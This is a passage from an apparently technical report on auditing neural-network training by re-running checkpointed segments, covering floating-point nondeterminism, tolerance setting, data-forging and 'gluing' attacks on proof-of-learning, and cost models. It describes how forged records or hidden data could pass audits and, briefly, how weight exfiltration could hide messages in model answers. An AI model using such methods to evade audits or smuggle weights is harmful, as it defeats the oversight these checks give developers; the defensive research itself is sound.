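Expert routing is one such choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists it among the causes of varying results when running a finished model, and training makes the same choice in every forward pass. When a token switches experts, its gradient also goes to a different expert. Suppose a batch has a million tokens and the model has 50 layers with routers, so each step involves 50 million choices. If the score gaps between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and rounding shifts each gap by 10^−6, up to about 500 choices could change. In a large mixture-of-experts model, such jumps could therefore happen at nearly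 every step and be a larger source of fresh noise.

Loss scaling can cause a rarer but larger jump in the difference between two runs. In FP16 training, very small gradients would round to zero, so the program multiplies the loss by a large number and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a scaled gradient is too large for FP16, the program skips the update and reduces the multiplier. A value just under 65,520 rounds to 65,504, the largest FP16 number, while 65,520 becomes infinity. A tiny difference in one gradient can therefore make one run skip an entire update that the other applies. BF16 has a much larger range, so BF16 training usually doesn't need loss scaling.

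Skipping every update whose gradient exceeds a limit creates a jump of this kind, but ordinary gradient clipping does not. If the clipping limit is 1, a gradient of size 0.9999999 stays as it is and one of size 1.0000001 shrinks to 1, so the two updates remain almost equal.

Rounding to a low-precision format can increase the distance between two runs. Suppose each weight is slightly above 1 and differs by 10^−7 between the runs. When both runs round their weights to BF16, about one weight in 78,000 rounds to a different value in each run, and those two values differ by 0.0078. The other differences disappear, and the average difference stays the same. But the usual measure of distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, gives large differences more influence, so it increases about 280-fold.

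Training programs commonly keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, which protects that copy from this rounding. The jumps still occur in the BF16 copy used for calculations and in the layers' outputs, and then enter the gradients.

### Different weights and answers, similar scores

Two runs can differ in their weights, in their answers to individual questions, and in their average quality, such as test accuracy. An early study by Summers and Dinneen (2021), *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed how large these differences can be. They trained a 14-layer image network twice, changing only one first-layer weight between runs, by the smallest amount possible in FP32 (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313).

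After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one had reached 41.27 per cent and the other 30.85 per cent. By the end of training, after 500 passes, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent, but their weights were very different.

The researchers repeated the one-bit experiment many times and on other tasks. The table shows how often two such runs gave different answers and how much the average score varied.

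| Task | Average score | Standard deviation of the score | Answers on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 90.0% | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 71.9% | 0.09 points | 20.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.14% | 0.035 points | 0.30% |
| Predicting text (Penn Treebank) | Perplexity of 75.49 | 0.19 | 17.7% |

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, two networks typically disagreed on about 1,060 images, but the number each classified correctly differed by only about 30. The totals were close because each network was right about a similar number of the images they disagreed on.

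Changing one bit had about the same effect as choosing new starting weights, which gave 10.7 per cent disagreement on CIFAR-10. Nondeterministic cuDNN routines alone gave 10.5 per cent. But runs of a linear model, which has no hidden layers, did not diverge after a one-bit change. Its loss surface has no ridges between valleys. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

A test score is poor evidence in an audit. Two honest runs can have different weights and the same score, and a trainer who replaced some of the data might also get that score.

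### Sensitivity early and late in training

Kwok and colleagues studied how a single difference grows when no new noise is added. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, perturbed the copy's weights once, and trained both on the same data with deterministic settings. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rose in between, the runs had ended in separate low-loss regions.

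For ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the runs to different valleys of the loss landscape. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of the training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. After half the training, only disturbances about 10 per cent the size of the initial weights had a visible effect. Training was more stable when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start, the batches were larger, or the network was wider and shallower, and less stable with Adam. No setting tested removed the sensitivity at the start.

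Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training mattered less. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let one source of variation, such as the data order, differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The two results are compatible because a changed data order disturbs every later step, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once. Rounding noise also disturbs every step, but far less than a change of batch does.

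In Kwok and colleagues' tests, pretrained models were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning than randomly initialized networks. But when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from several points in its pretraining, later starting points could be less stable. As in the smaller models, earlier and larger disturbances made the runs diverge more.

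### Measured differences on real hardware

Differences between runs can remain small when training is short. In an experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, 1,000 runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights, but all the models reached a similar loss, and their outputs differed by only a few millionths on average. The mean relative difference between weights, on their scale, was 1.414 after one pass through the data and 1.418 after ten. They interpret this increase as noise compounding, but it is tiny compared with the spread of values around the mean, which grew from 0.05 to 0.23.

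The researchers also used a chip from Groq, which gives repeatable results because it fixes the timing of every instruction before the program starts. They ran finished models and single operations on it but no training, so the Groq results don't show how differences develop during training. Their control for training was a set of GPU runs with deterministic kernels, which agreed exactly.

When Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2 without their rounding log, the weights from different GPU types moved further apart during training. Repeated runs on the same GPU type gave identical weights. The researchers also compared the effect of GPU type with that of data order, averaging over ten pairs of models for each.

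| What differed | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Data order | 133.2 | 5.3 |

Changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU, and the outputs about 20 times as far. The researchers do not state which model these figures describe. If the difference of 1.1 were spread evenly over the weights, each weight would differ by about 0.0002 in ResNet-50 or 0.0001 in GPT-2.

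This gap seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's finding that every source of variation had about the same effect. The figures would be easier to reconcile if they came from GPT-2, which started from pretrained weights and trained for only about 2,100 steps. Hardware noise would then have had less time to grow as large as the difference that a new data order causes.

### A billion-parameter model trained again

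In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a language model with a billion parameters. The original run, on 100 billion tokens, came from the public collection DataDecide. The new runs used H200 GPUs, with the original code, seed and data order, and starting weights identical to the last bit. They differed from each other only through GPU nondeterminism, but they also differed from the original in hardware and software.

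The rerun's weights diverged from the original's at the first step. By the end, the cosine similarity between them was 0.110, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Runs with different seeds had a similarity of 0.0004. If two sets of weights have the same overall size, a similarity of 0.110 means they are about 94 per cent as far apart as two unrelated sets.

The models' behaviour diverged too. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training and tested it on about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models. The average correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and the reruns correlated only slightly more than that with the original and with each other.

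Two copies of one pretrained model correlated at 0.984 after receiving their safety training in a different order. Like the results of Kwok and colleagues, this suggests that fine-tuning magnifies differences much less than a full pretraining run does.

The reruns mean that an auditor learns little about the recorded final weights by repeating ordinary pretraining from its first step, because an honest repetition can end almost as far from those weights as a run with a different seed.

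### Restarting from each checkpoint

An auditor can avoid this drift by checking each segment separately, because loading the trainer's checkpoint resets the difference to zero. Only noise from that segment can then contribute to the reproduction error, which is the distance between the weights the trainer recorded at the end of the segment and the weights the auditor computes. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state at full precision, because otherwise the two runs would already differ at the first step.

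With shorter segments, differences have less time to grow, but the trainer has to save more checkpoints. The table applies the earlier formula to a run of 10,000 steps, with e = 10^−7 and g = 0.01. The storage figures are for a model with 8 billion weights trained with Adam, at 12 bytes per weight.

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints | Storage | Reproduction error at the end of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
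| 10 | 1,000 | 96 TB | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.6 TB | 0.000017 |
| 500 | 20 | 1.9 TB | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.96 TB | 0.21 |

With segments of 100 steps, the auditor could set a tolerance about 12,000 times tighter than with segments of 1,000.

Very short segments help less than the table suggests, because the weights also have less time to move. If the weights moved the same distance in the same direction at every step, the error as a share of the total distance moved would be 1.05 times its one-step value after 10 steps, 1.7 times after 100 and about 2,100 times after 1,000. Keeping segments to about 1/g steps or fewer, which is 100 here, therefore gives most of the benefit.

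The auditor can estimate g by running the same stretch of training twice on the relevant hardware and measuring the distance after k steps and again after 2k. Under the formula, the ratio of the second distance to the first is (1+g)^k + 1. In the example, the distance rises from 0.000017 after 100 steps to 0.000063 after 200, a ratio of 3.7. A ratio of 2 would mean steady accumulation without growth, and a ratio of about 1.4 would suggest random noise that partly cancels. Because the growth rate changes during training, the auditor would have to repeat the test at several points. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that checkpoints should be closest together at the very beginning.

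Jumps can still produce a large error in a short segment. The trainer could log skipped updates and the experts chosen for each token so that the auditor can make the same choices. As with a rounding log, the auditor should follow an entry only where its own calculation is close to a tie or a threshold.

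## Setting a tolerance that separates noise from forgery

An auditor who starts every segment from the trainer's checkpoint still has to decide how large a reproduction error to accept. If the tolerance is too small, honest trainers fail the audit, but if it is too large, a false record can pass.

### Proof-of-learning

The practice of re-running segments and accepting small differences comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who trained it, and a developer who spreads training over other people's computers to be able to check their work. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. The auditor re-runs a segment from the recorded weights W(t) to get W′(t+k), and the reproduction error is

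ε(t) = d(W(t+k), W′(t+k))

where W(t+k) are the weights the trainer recorded and d is a measure of distance. A common choice is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The auditor accepts the segment if ε(t) is no larger than the tolerance δ, which has to satisfy

max ε(t) < δ < d_ref

The maximum on the left is the largest error in any honest segment. The term on the right, d_ref, is the distance between two finished models with the same design and dataset but different starting weights and batches. The scheme works only if the honest error is far below d_ref, which leaves room for a tolerance between them. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the largest error by d_ref. A result of 0 means perfect reproduction, and a result of 1 means the re-run ended as far from the record as a separately trained model would.

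The table gives their results for ResNet-20, a small image network trained for 78,000 steps. The last three columns are fractions of d_ref.

| Distance | d_ref | Re-running one step | Re-running everything | Everything, with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 27,205 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ℓ2 distance | 71.4 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Largest single difference | 2.68 | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
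| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |

A full re-run ended almost as far from the record as an unrelated model did. With a checkpoint for every pass through the data (390 steps), the error was well below 1. Many trainers save checkpoints that often anyway, so the scheme needs little extra storage. PyTorch's 2020 deterministic operations roughly halved the full-run error for ResNet-20 but did not reduce it for the larger ResNet-50. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

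d_ref is much too generous as an upper limit for a single segment. A segment of 100 steps covers 0.13 per cent of a 78,000-step run, but a tolerance of 0.1 · d_ref would let the recorded weights differ from the recomputed ones by a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) criticizes an experiment that used these values. SciCheck uses a better yardstick, the distance the weights moved during the segment.

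### Which segments to check

Jia and colleagues have the auditor re-run the Q segments in each pass where the weights moved furthest. They reason that honest updates tend to be small, while a false record is likely to contain a large jump where unrelated parts meet. One test record contained a single such jump, which was much larger than any honest update, so checking the largest update in each pass would have found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

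A trainer who knows this rule can influence which segments the auditor selects, so Jia and colleagues suggest adding some randomly chosen segments. Fang and colleagues point out that checking part of a record is as good as checking all of it only if the checked part contains an invalid update whenever the full record does. Nobody knows how to find such a part, and update size alone is not enough to identify it.

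The auditor also has to check where the run began, since a thief could take a finished model, train it a little further and claim to have started from lucky random weights. Jia and colleagues test whether each layer's starting weights fit the random distribution that the trainer claims to have used. The test is sensitive enough that, on average, at least one layer failed it after seven training steps for ResNet-20 and after one for ResNet-50. An auditor who has the seed can also regenerate the starting weights and compare them directly.

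### False alarms and misses

A tolerance can fail by causing the auditor to reject an honest segment (a false alarm) or accept a false one (a miss).

Suppose errors are typically around 10^−6 in honest segments and 10^−4 in false ones. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for honest segments and 1 for false ones. The distributions overlap, so no tolerance separates them completely.

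| Tolerance | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5.5 (about 0.0000032) | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 10^−5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

These rates are for one segment. If the auditor checks 20 segments with a tolerance of 10^−5, an honest trainer fails at least one check with probability 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37 per cent. Reducing this to 1 per cent requires a tolerance of about 4.4 × 10^−5, at which 36 per cent of false segments pass. The auditor would still catch most trainers who falsified a lot of the record, because five false segments that were checked would all pass only 0.6 per cent of the time. A trainer who falsified only one segment would escape detection at least 36 per cent of the time.

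This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a difference in hardware can raise the error in every segment at once. An auditor can measure the noise in honest segments, but the distribution for false segments is a guess, because a forger chooses what to falsify and can aim for small errors.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any required acceptance rate for honest updates has a smallest tolerance that achieves it. If false updates follow a known distribution, any limit on the share accepted has a largest tolerance that stays within that limit. The auditor cannot meet both requirements if the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest updates is above the largest that keeps out enough false ones. In the example, accepting 97.7 per cent of honest segments requires a tolerance of at least 10^−5, but accepting no more than 2.3 per cent of false ones requires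 a tolerance of at most 10^−6. A tolerance of 10^−6 would reject half of the honest segments. The auditor then has to reduce the honest noise, for example with shorter segments or matching hardware.

### Measuring noise and forgeries together

In data forging, the trainer keeps the real checkpoints but lists different training examples, perhaps to hide the use of private or copyrighted data. The forgery can pass only if the substitute examples produce nearly the same update as the real ones. Earlier studies claimed that the remaining differences looked like ordinary noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested this claim by measuring both the differences and the noise.

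They first recorded honest training of four networks, repeated each step ten times from its checkpoint, and noted the largest ℓ2 distance. In FP32, no error was larger than about 10^−6. Changing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of about ten. Larger models did not have larger errors, since a transformer with about 660,000 weights had more noise than an image network with 5.7 million. Training in 16-bit formats increased the noise considerably:

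| Model | Weights | Largest error, FP16 | Largest error, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, census data | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10^−6 | 1.2 × 10^−4 |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10^−6 | 6.6 × 10^−5 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | Not reported |
| VGGmini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10^−5 | 6.0 × 10^−4 |

They also recomputed LeNet's FP32 training on two types of GPU, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100:

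| Software setting | Same GPU type | Different GPU types |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10^−8 | 10^−7 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10^−6 |

When the seeds, hardware and software matched, deterministic settings removed the error. When the GPU types differed, the same settings made the error about ten times larger than the default settings did. An auditor who measured noise only on an RTX 4090 might set the tolerance at 10^−8 and reject an honest trainer who had used a V100, because that trainer's error could be 100 times the limit. The auditor therefore has to measure noise on every combination of hardware an honest trainer might use.

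Suliman and colleagues then applied published forging methods to the same records and compared the errors with the largest honest error.

| Examples replaced | Format | Forgery error relative to the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | FP32 and FP16 | At least 10,000 times |
| Whole batch | BF16 | About 100 times |
| One example in a batch | FP32 and FP16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
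| One example in 100 | BF16 | From about equal to about 10 times |

They conclude that an auditor can detect the existing forgeries if the tolerance is no larger than the floating-point error between honest runs. The evidence for this is strong when the trainer replaces whole batches, but weak when the trainer replaces a single example in BF16 training.

The size of one example's contribution explains the difference. With plain gradient descent, replacing example x with x′ in a batch of b examples changes the update by

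(η/b) · |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the gradient for one example and η the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.01, as in these experiments, b is 100, and the two gradients differ by 1. The update then changes by 0.0001, which is 10,000 times LeNet's FP32 noise but less than twice its BF16 noise. Examples that the model already handles well have small gradients, so replacing them changes even less. Suliman and colleagues found that forgery errors did follow the model's loss on the replaced example.

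A forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including early in training, when its gradient is usually large. If the run passes through the data many times, the auditor has many chances to find a bad replacement. Language models often see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, which gives the auditor far fewer chances. They also train in BF16, and with batches of millions of tokens, a single document has very little effect on an update. The experiments cover only single steps of small models, so they don't show how well a tolerance would protect against such a replacement in a large run.

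Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches could have exactly the same gradient. They prove that this is impossible for batches of one example in a fully connected network. It can happen with larger batches if pixels may take any real value. However, they know of no efficient way to find a substitute batch made of valid images, and they conjecture that the search may be infeasible. A substitute with exactly the same gradient would pass any workable tolerance, but it would probably still fail a hash comparison, because gradients that are equal in exact arithmetic would round differently on a real machine when computed from different batches.

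### Is zero error a realistic demand?

In an earlier study, Baluta and colleagues argued that auditors should accept no error, since re-running training with the original seeds, software and hardware always reproduces the same bits. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero tolerance is possible, and perhaps necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. They call it unrealistic as a general rule because the auditor may not have the original hardware, and their own deterministic runs differed between GPU types.

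Exact methods such as rounding logs and OPEN-1B's kernels have since weakened this objection. If a trainer adopts one before the run, an auditor can reasonably demand zero error even on different hardware, provided the overhead is acceptable. The objection still holds for a run already completed with ordinary kernels on hardware the auditor can't get. The auditor of such a run needs a tolerance until emulators cover the whole backward pass.

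### Why there is no proof of security

Later work produced false records that pass loose tolerances. Fang and colleagues, several of whom helped design the original scheme, explain why nobody can yet prove that a better-chosen tolerance would reject all such records.

Such a proof would have to start from the smallest tolerance that still accepts honest updates. Finding it requires knowing how training noise is distributed at each step, which depends on the hardware, the software, the current weights and the training settings. Jia and colleagues used a single δ because they assumed the distribution was the same at every step. If the noise varies, a tolerance large enough for the noisiest step is looser than necessary for the others. No existing theory of training predicts the noise well enough to set the tolerance for each step.

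Fang and colleagues describe another gap in the theory, unrelated to rounding. Someone who has the final weights might be able to construct a valid training history for them with less computation than training requires. Ruling this out would mean solving open problems in learning theory. Exact comparison removes the need for a tolerance but leaves this gap open, which is one reason trainers should commit to their data and settings in advance.

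As a partial improvement, Fang and colleagues scale the tolerance to the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ the recomputed one, the auditor accepts only if

|g − g′| < α · min(|g|, |g′|)

This also limits the angle between the two updates to less than 2 · arcsin(α/2), which is 60 degrees for α = 1 and about 6 degrees for α = 0.1. Even α = 1 was enough to reject all the false records they tested, though they do not claim it would reject every possible one.

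### Error bounds for single operations

The difference between two sets of weights combines rounding errors from many operations. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Its system checks the output of finished models. A provider's result stands unless an auditor challenges it within a set time. If one does, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, as in Arun and colleagues' method, but the auditor looks for the first outputs that differ by more than the tolerance rather than the first mismatched hash. Both sides agree on that operation's inputs, so earlier rounding doesn't affect the comparison.

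One way to judge this operation is to calculate how large its rounding error could be. For a sum of n numbers, Yao and colleagues replace the worst-case factor (n − 1)u with about 4√(n − 1) · u, where u is the unit roundoff. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the true error stays within this bound at least 99.93 per cent of the time. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, the bound is 0.000015 times the sum of absolute values, compared with 0.00024 in the worst case. An operation with several stages, such as softmax, needs a bound for each stage:

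error of f ≤ Σ |∂f/∂x_i| · (error of x_i) + u · |f|

The first term carries forward the errors in the stage's inputs, and the second adds the stage's own rounding error. Yao and colleagues restart the bound from zero at each operation, because worst-case bounds carried through a whole network would be too loose to use.

They also measured thresholds directly. They ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared every operation's outputs between each pair of GPUs. For each operation, they recorded the whole distribution of differences, took the highest values across all pairs and inputs, and tripled them as a safety margin. In transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

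Yao and colleagues tested the limits by searching for small changes to a model's intermediate results that would stay within the tolerance but still change the model's answer. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of target answers.

| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
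| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

No change succeeded even when the researchers made the measured thresholds three times looser. The thresholds also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 0.3 per cent for similar inputs and GPUs. A worst-case bound never rejects honest rounding, but it can leave a lot of room for tampering, as the BERT result shows.

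All these tests used FP32 and covered only the forward pass. The theoretical bounds also assume that the hardware rounds to the nearest value, but Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores cut off the extra digits. BF16 training would need new bounds and new measurements.

### Applying operation-level checks to training

A training step is also a sequence of operations, so the same approach could extend to the backward pass and the optimizer. Checking each operation from agreed inputs keeps differences from accumulating across operations, just as checkpoints do across segments.

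The auditor would need the intermediate results, which are far too large to save throughout a long run. The trainer could recreate them by re-running only the disputed segment, but without deterministic kernels the second run would not exactly match the recorded one. One solution is for the trainer to use deterministic kernels on a single type of GPU, and for the auditor to re-run the segment on another type and allow a tolerance for each operation. The trainer can then recreate the original intermediate results, and different types of GPU don't have to produce identical results.

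The right tolerance also depends on the optimizer. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss, almost regardless of the gradient's size. If a gradient is so close to zero that rounding changes its sign, two honest runs move that weight in opposite directions and end up about 2η apart. Later steps are less extreme because Adam averages over earlier gradients, but a tolerance measured with plain gradient descent, as in Suliman and colleagues' experiments, may still be far too tight for Adam. An operation-level check avoids this problem by comparing the gradients first and then checking Adam's arithmetic from the agreed gradients.

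### Statistical tests on generated text

For text from a finished model, *DiFR* replaces a yes-or-no comparison with a score for each token. The provider and the auditor share a seed, so both add the same noise n_i when picking a token, as in SGLang's deterministic mode. With the auditor's scores z_i and temperature T, the divergence for the provider's token t is

D = max_i (z_i + T · n_i) − (z_t + T · n_t)

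Each token's score, D, is 0 if the auditor would have picked the same token, small if the two best tokens were nearly tied, and large if the provider's token was an unlikely choice. The auditor caps extreme values, averages D over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the auditor needs many tokens to detect a small but persistent change. With about 300 tokens, the auditor could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Storing the attention cache in 8 bits has a subtler effect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

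The result depends on which runs count as honest. When the researchers pooled runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 and H200 GPUs, the noise among honest runs was large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left it out of the honest group. Anyone who sets a tolerance has to make a similar decision about which differences to permit.

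A second test in *DiFR* compares activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The provider compresses them with a random projection and sends a few numbers per token. The test detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It can't show that the provider sampled the text honestly, because the provider could run the correct model over text from any source.

An auditor could apply the token test directly to logged answers from reinforcement learning if the trainer also recorded the seeds and weights behind each answer. For weight updates, the auditor could similarly average reproduction errors over many segments. That would help reveal a persistent change, such as training in a lower precision than the trainer claimed, but it would do little to detect a single replaced document, whose effect disappears in the average. In a *DiFR* test with a simulated fault in 1 per cent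 of tokens, the average also missed a mild version of the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Statistics that give more weight to rare, large deviations worked better.

### How much freedom a tolerance leaves

Any tolerance above zero lets a dishonest trainer choose among many records that would all pass. This choice is easy to estimate for generated text. *DiFR* reports that when honest runs disagree on a token, there are usually only two or three alternatives. If 20 tokens in every 1,000 leave a choice of three, the provider can hide at most 20 · log2(3), or about 32 bits. The true limit may be higher, because some near-ties produce no mismatch in an honest run. If the provider could choose all 1,000 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 150,000, it could hide about 17,000 bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* applies the same method to the case where someone smuggles out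 a model's weights by hiding messages in its answers.

Weights leave much more room for hidden data. If a tolerance lets each FP32 weight differ by up to eight steps in either direction, each weight can take 17 values, enough to encode about 4 bits. A checkpoint with 8 billion weights could therefore hide about 4 gigabytes.

Such small changes may have almost no effect on what the model does. If G is the size of the loss gradient at the recomputed weights and h is the largest curvature nearby, moving the weights by a distance δ changes the loss by at most

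G · δ + ½ · h · δ²

With G = 1, h = 100 and δ = 0.0001, the average loss at one checkpoint changes by at most about 0.0001, but the answer to a particular question could change more.

The choice of distance also affects which forgeries pass. If each of 8 billion weights has an honest error of about 10^−8, the ℓ2 distance is 10^−8 times the square root of 8 billion, or about 0.0009. With a tolerance of that size, a record would also pass if a single weight had changed by 0.0009, about 90,000 times its honest error. Adding a limit on the largest single difference prevents this, and separate limits for each layer further restrict which changes can pass.

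Deviations within the limit for each segment can accumulate over the whole run, because each segment starts from the recorded checkpoint, including any deviation the auditor has already accepted. If differences neither grow nor shrink, the total deviation after m segments is at most m · δ. If they grow by 1 per cent per step, a deviation becomes about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, as long as it remains small enough for the growth formula to apply. Noise from honest training grows too, but a dishonest trainer could try several permitted deviations and keep the one with the most useful result. Requiring exact replay prevents the trainer from choosing among numerical deviations, but the trainer can still try different seeds or data orders unless something outside the trainer's control fixes them before the run begins.

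## What an audit by re-execution costs in total

The total cost of an audit depends on both the slowdown in training and the auditor's re-runs. Deterministic kernels slow down every training step, including those nobody checks. The auditor re-runs only selected segments, but this can still be very expensive if each re-run is slow.

### The cost formula

Let t be the extra computation that determinism adds to the training run, s the share of segments that the auditor re-runs, and f the cost of re-running a segment divided by the ordinary cost of training it. As a fraction of the ordinary cost of the whole run, the audit costs

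C = t + s · f

Suppose a run has 10,000 equal segments and the auditor re-runs 300 of them, or 3 per cent. Deterministic kernels add 5 per cent to the training, which is towards the lower end of the range that the kernel measurements suggest. The auditor's cluster is smaller and less efficient than the trainer's, so f is 1.5. The audit then costs

0.05 + 0.03 · 1.5 = 0.095

or 9.5 per cent of the training compute.

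The trainer could avoid the 5 per cent by keeping the usual kernels and leaving the auditor to emulate the trainer's GPUs in software. If emulation makes each re-run take 100 times as much computation as ordinary training, checking 3 per cent of the run would take 0.03 · 100 = 3 times as much computation as the run itself. The factor of 100 is optimistic for now, since the Hawkeye emulator took about 180,000 times as long as a GPU to multiply two large matrices. The approach also requires the usual kernels to be free of races, and those for the backward pass often aren't.

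The two methods cost the same when the emulator's slowdown is

f + t/s = 1.5 + 0.05/0.03 ≈ 3.2

An emulator therefore saves computation in this example only if it re-runs a segment with less than about 3.2 times the usual computation. This break-even multiple rises when the auditor re-runs fewer segments, because the trainer's 5 per cent overhead stays the same.

| Segments re-run, out of 10,000 | Total cost with deterministic kernels | Break-even slowdown for an emulator |
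|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.15% | 51.5 |
| 5 | 5.08% | 101.5 |

An emulator with a 100-fold slowdown would be cheaper only if the auditor re-ran five segments or fewer, which is too few for most purposes.

### How many segments to re-run

If a share p of the segments is false, and the auditor re-runs n segments chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is about

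1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 of 10,000 segments are false, p is 1 per cent, and an auditor who re-runs 300 segments has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. Re-running five gives only a 5 per cent chance.

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every false segment in the sample. If 36 per cent of false segments pass, as in the earlier example of a loose tolerance, the chance of detection falls from 95 to about 86 per cent.

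If the trainer divides the same run into 100,000 segments and 1 per cent are false, the auditor still needs only 300 re-runs. These cover 0.3 per cent of the training, so the audit costs 5.45 per cent instead of 9.5. The break-even for an emulator rises to about 18.

But shorter segments require more checkpoints, which take up storage. Shavit lists storage as one of three ongoing overheads of his scheme, along with the pauses to save checkpoints and the computation for the checks. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained with Adam, a checkpoint at 12 bytes per weight takes 19.2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints take 192,000 terabytes.

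A trainer with deterministic kernels could save every tenth checkpoint, keep only hashes of the rest, and recreate the missing ones when the auditor asks. Recreating them for 300 randomly chosen segments would take about 12 per cent of the training compute on average, more than the audit itself. Alternatively, the auditor could choose segments every week during the run, and the trainer could then delete the other checkpoints. In a 100-day run, this would reduce storage by a factor of about 14, but the auditor could not later check a segment that had seemed harmless.

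### When only a few segments are false

Random sampling works well when a substantial share of the record is false, but badly against a trainer who needs to falsify only one or two segments.

| False segments, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 re-runs include one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those re-runs plus determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 | 44% |
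| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | 148% |

One false segment can hide training on forbidden data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a trainer who "glues" two runs together. The record begins with checkpoints from an innocent run, then switches to the later checkpoints of another run, whose early training used forbidden data. Every segment can be genuine except the one where the runs meet, and re-running 300 segments would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

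A clean audit therefore puts a limit on how much of the record is likely to be false, but doesn't show that all of it is genuine. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, as a better defence against gluing than re-running segments at random.

### Cheap tests on every segment

Choi and colleagues developed such tests from a habit of language models, which briefly overfit to the text they have just trained on. At the checkpoint after a segment, the loss on that segment's data is unusually low compared with the loss on text the model has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define memorization as

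M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

They then measure how much M rises between the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the trainer used the claimed data in the claimed order, M for each example usually rises most in the segment where that example belongs.

The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. Suppose the auditor picks a threshold for the rise that 10 per cent of unseen examples fall below. If the trainer skipped half of a segment's data, the skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so at least 5 per cent of the claimed examples should fall below the threshold. If only 1 per cent do, the trainer skipped at most about 10 per cent of the segment's data.

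The auditor samples 1 per cent of each segment's data and calculates four losses for each sampled example: two for the example itself, before and after the segment, and one each for a random training example and an unseen example. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training update on the same example. The tests therefore add

4 · 0.01 / 3 ≈ 0.013

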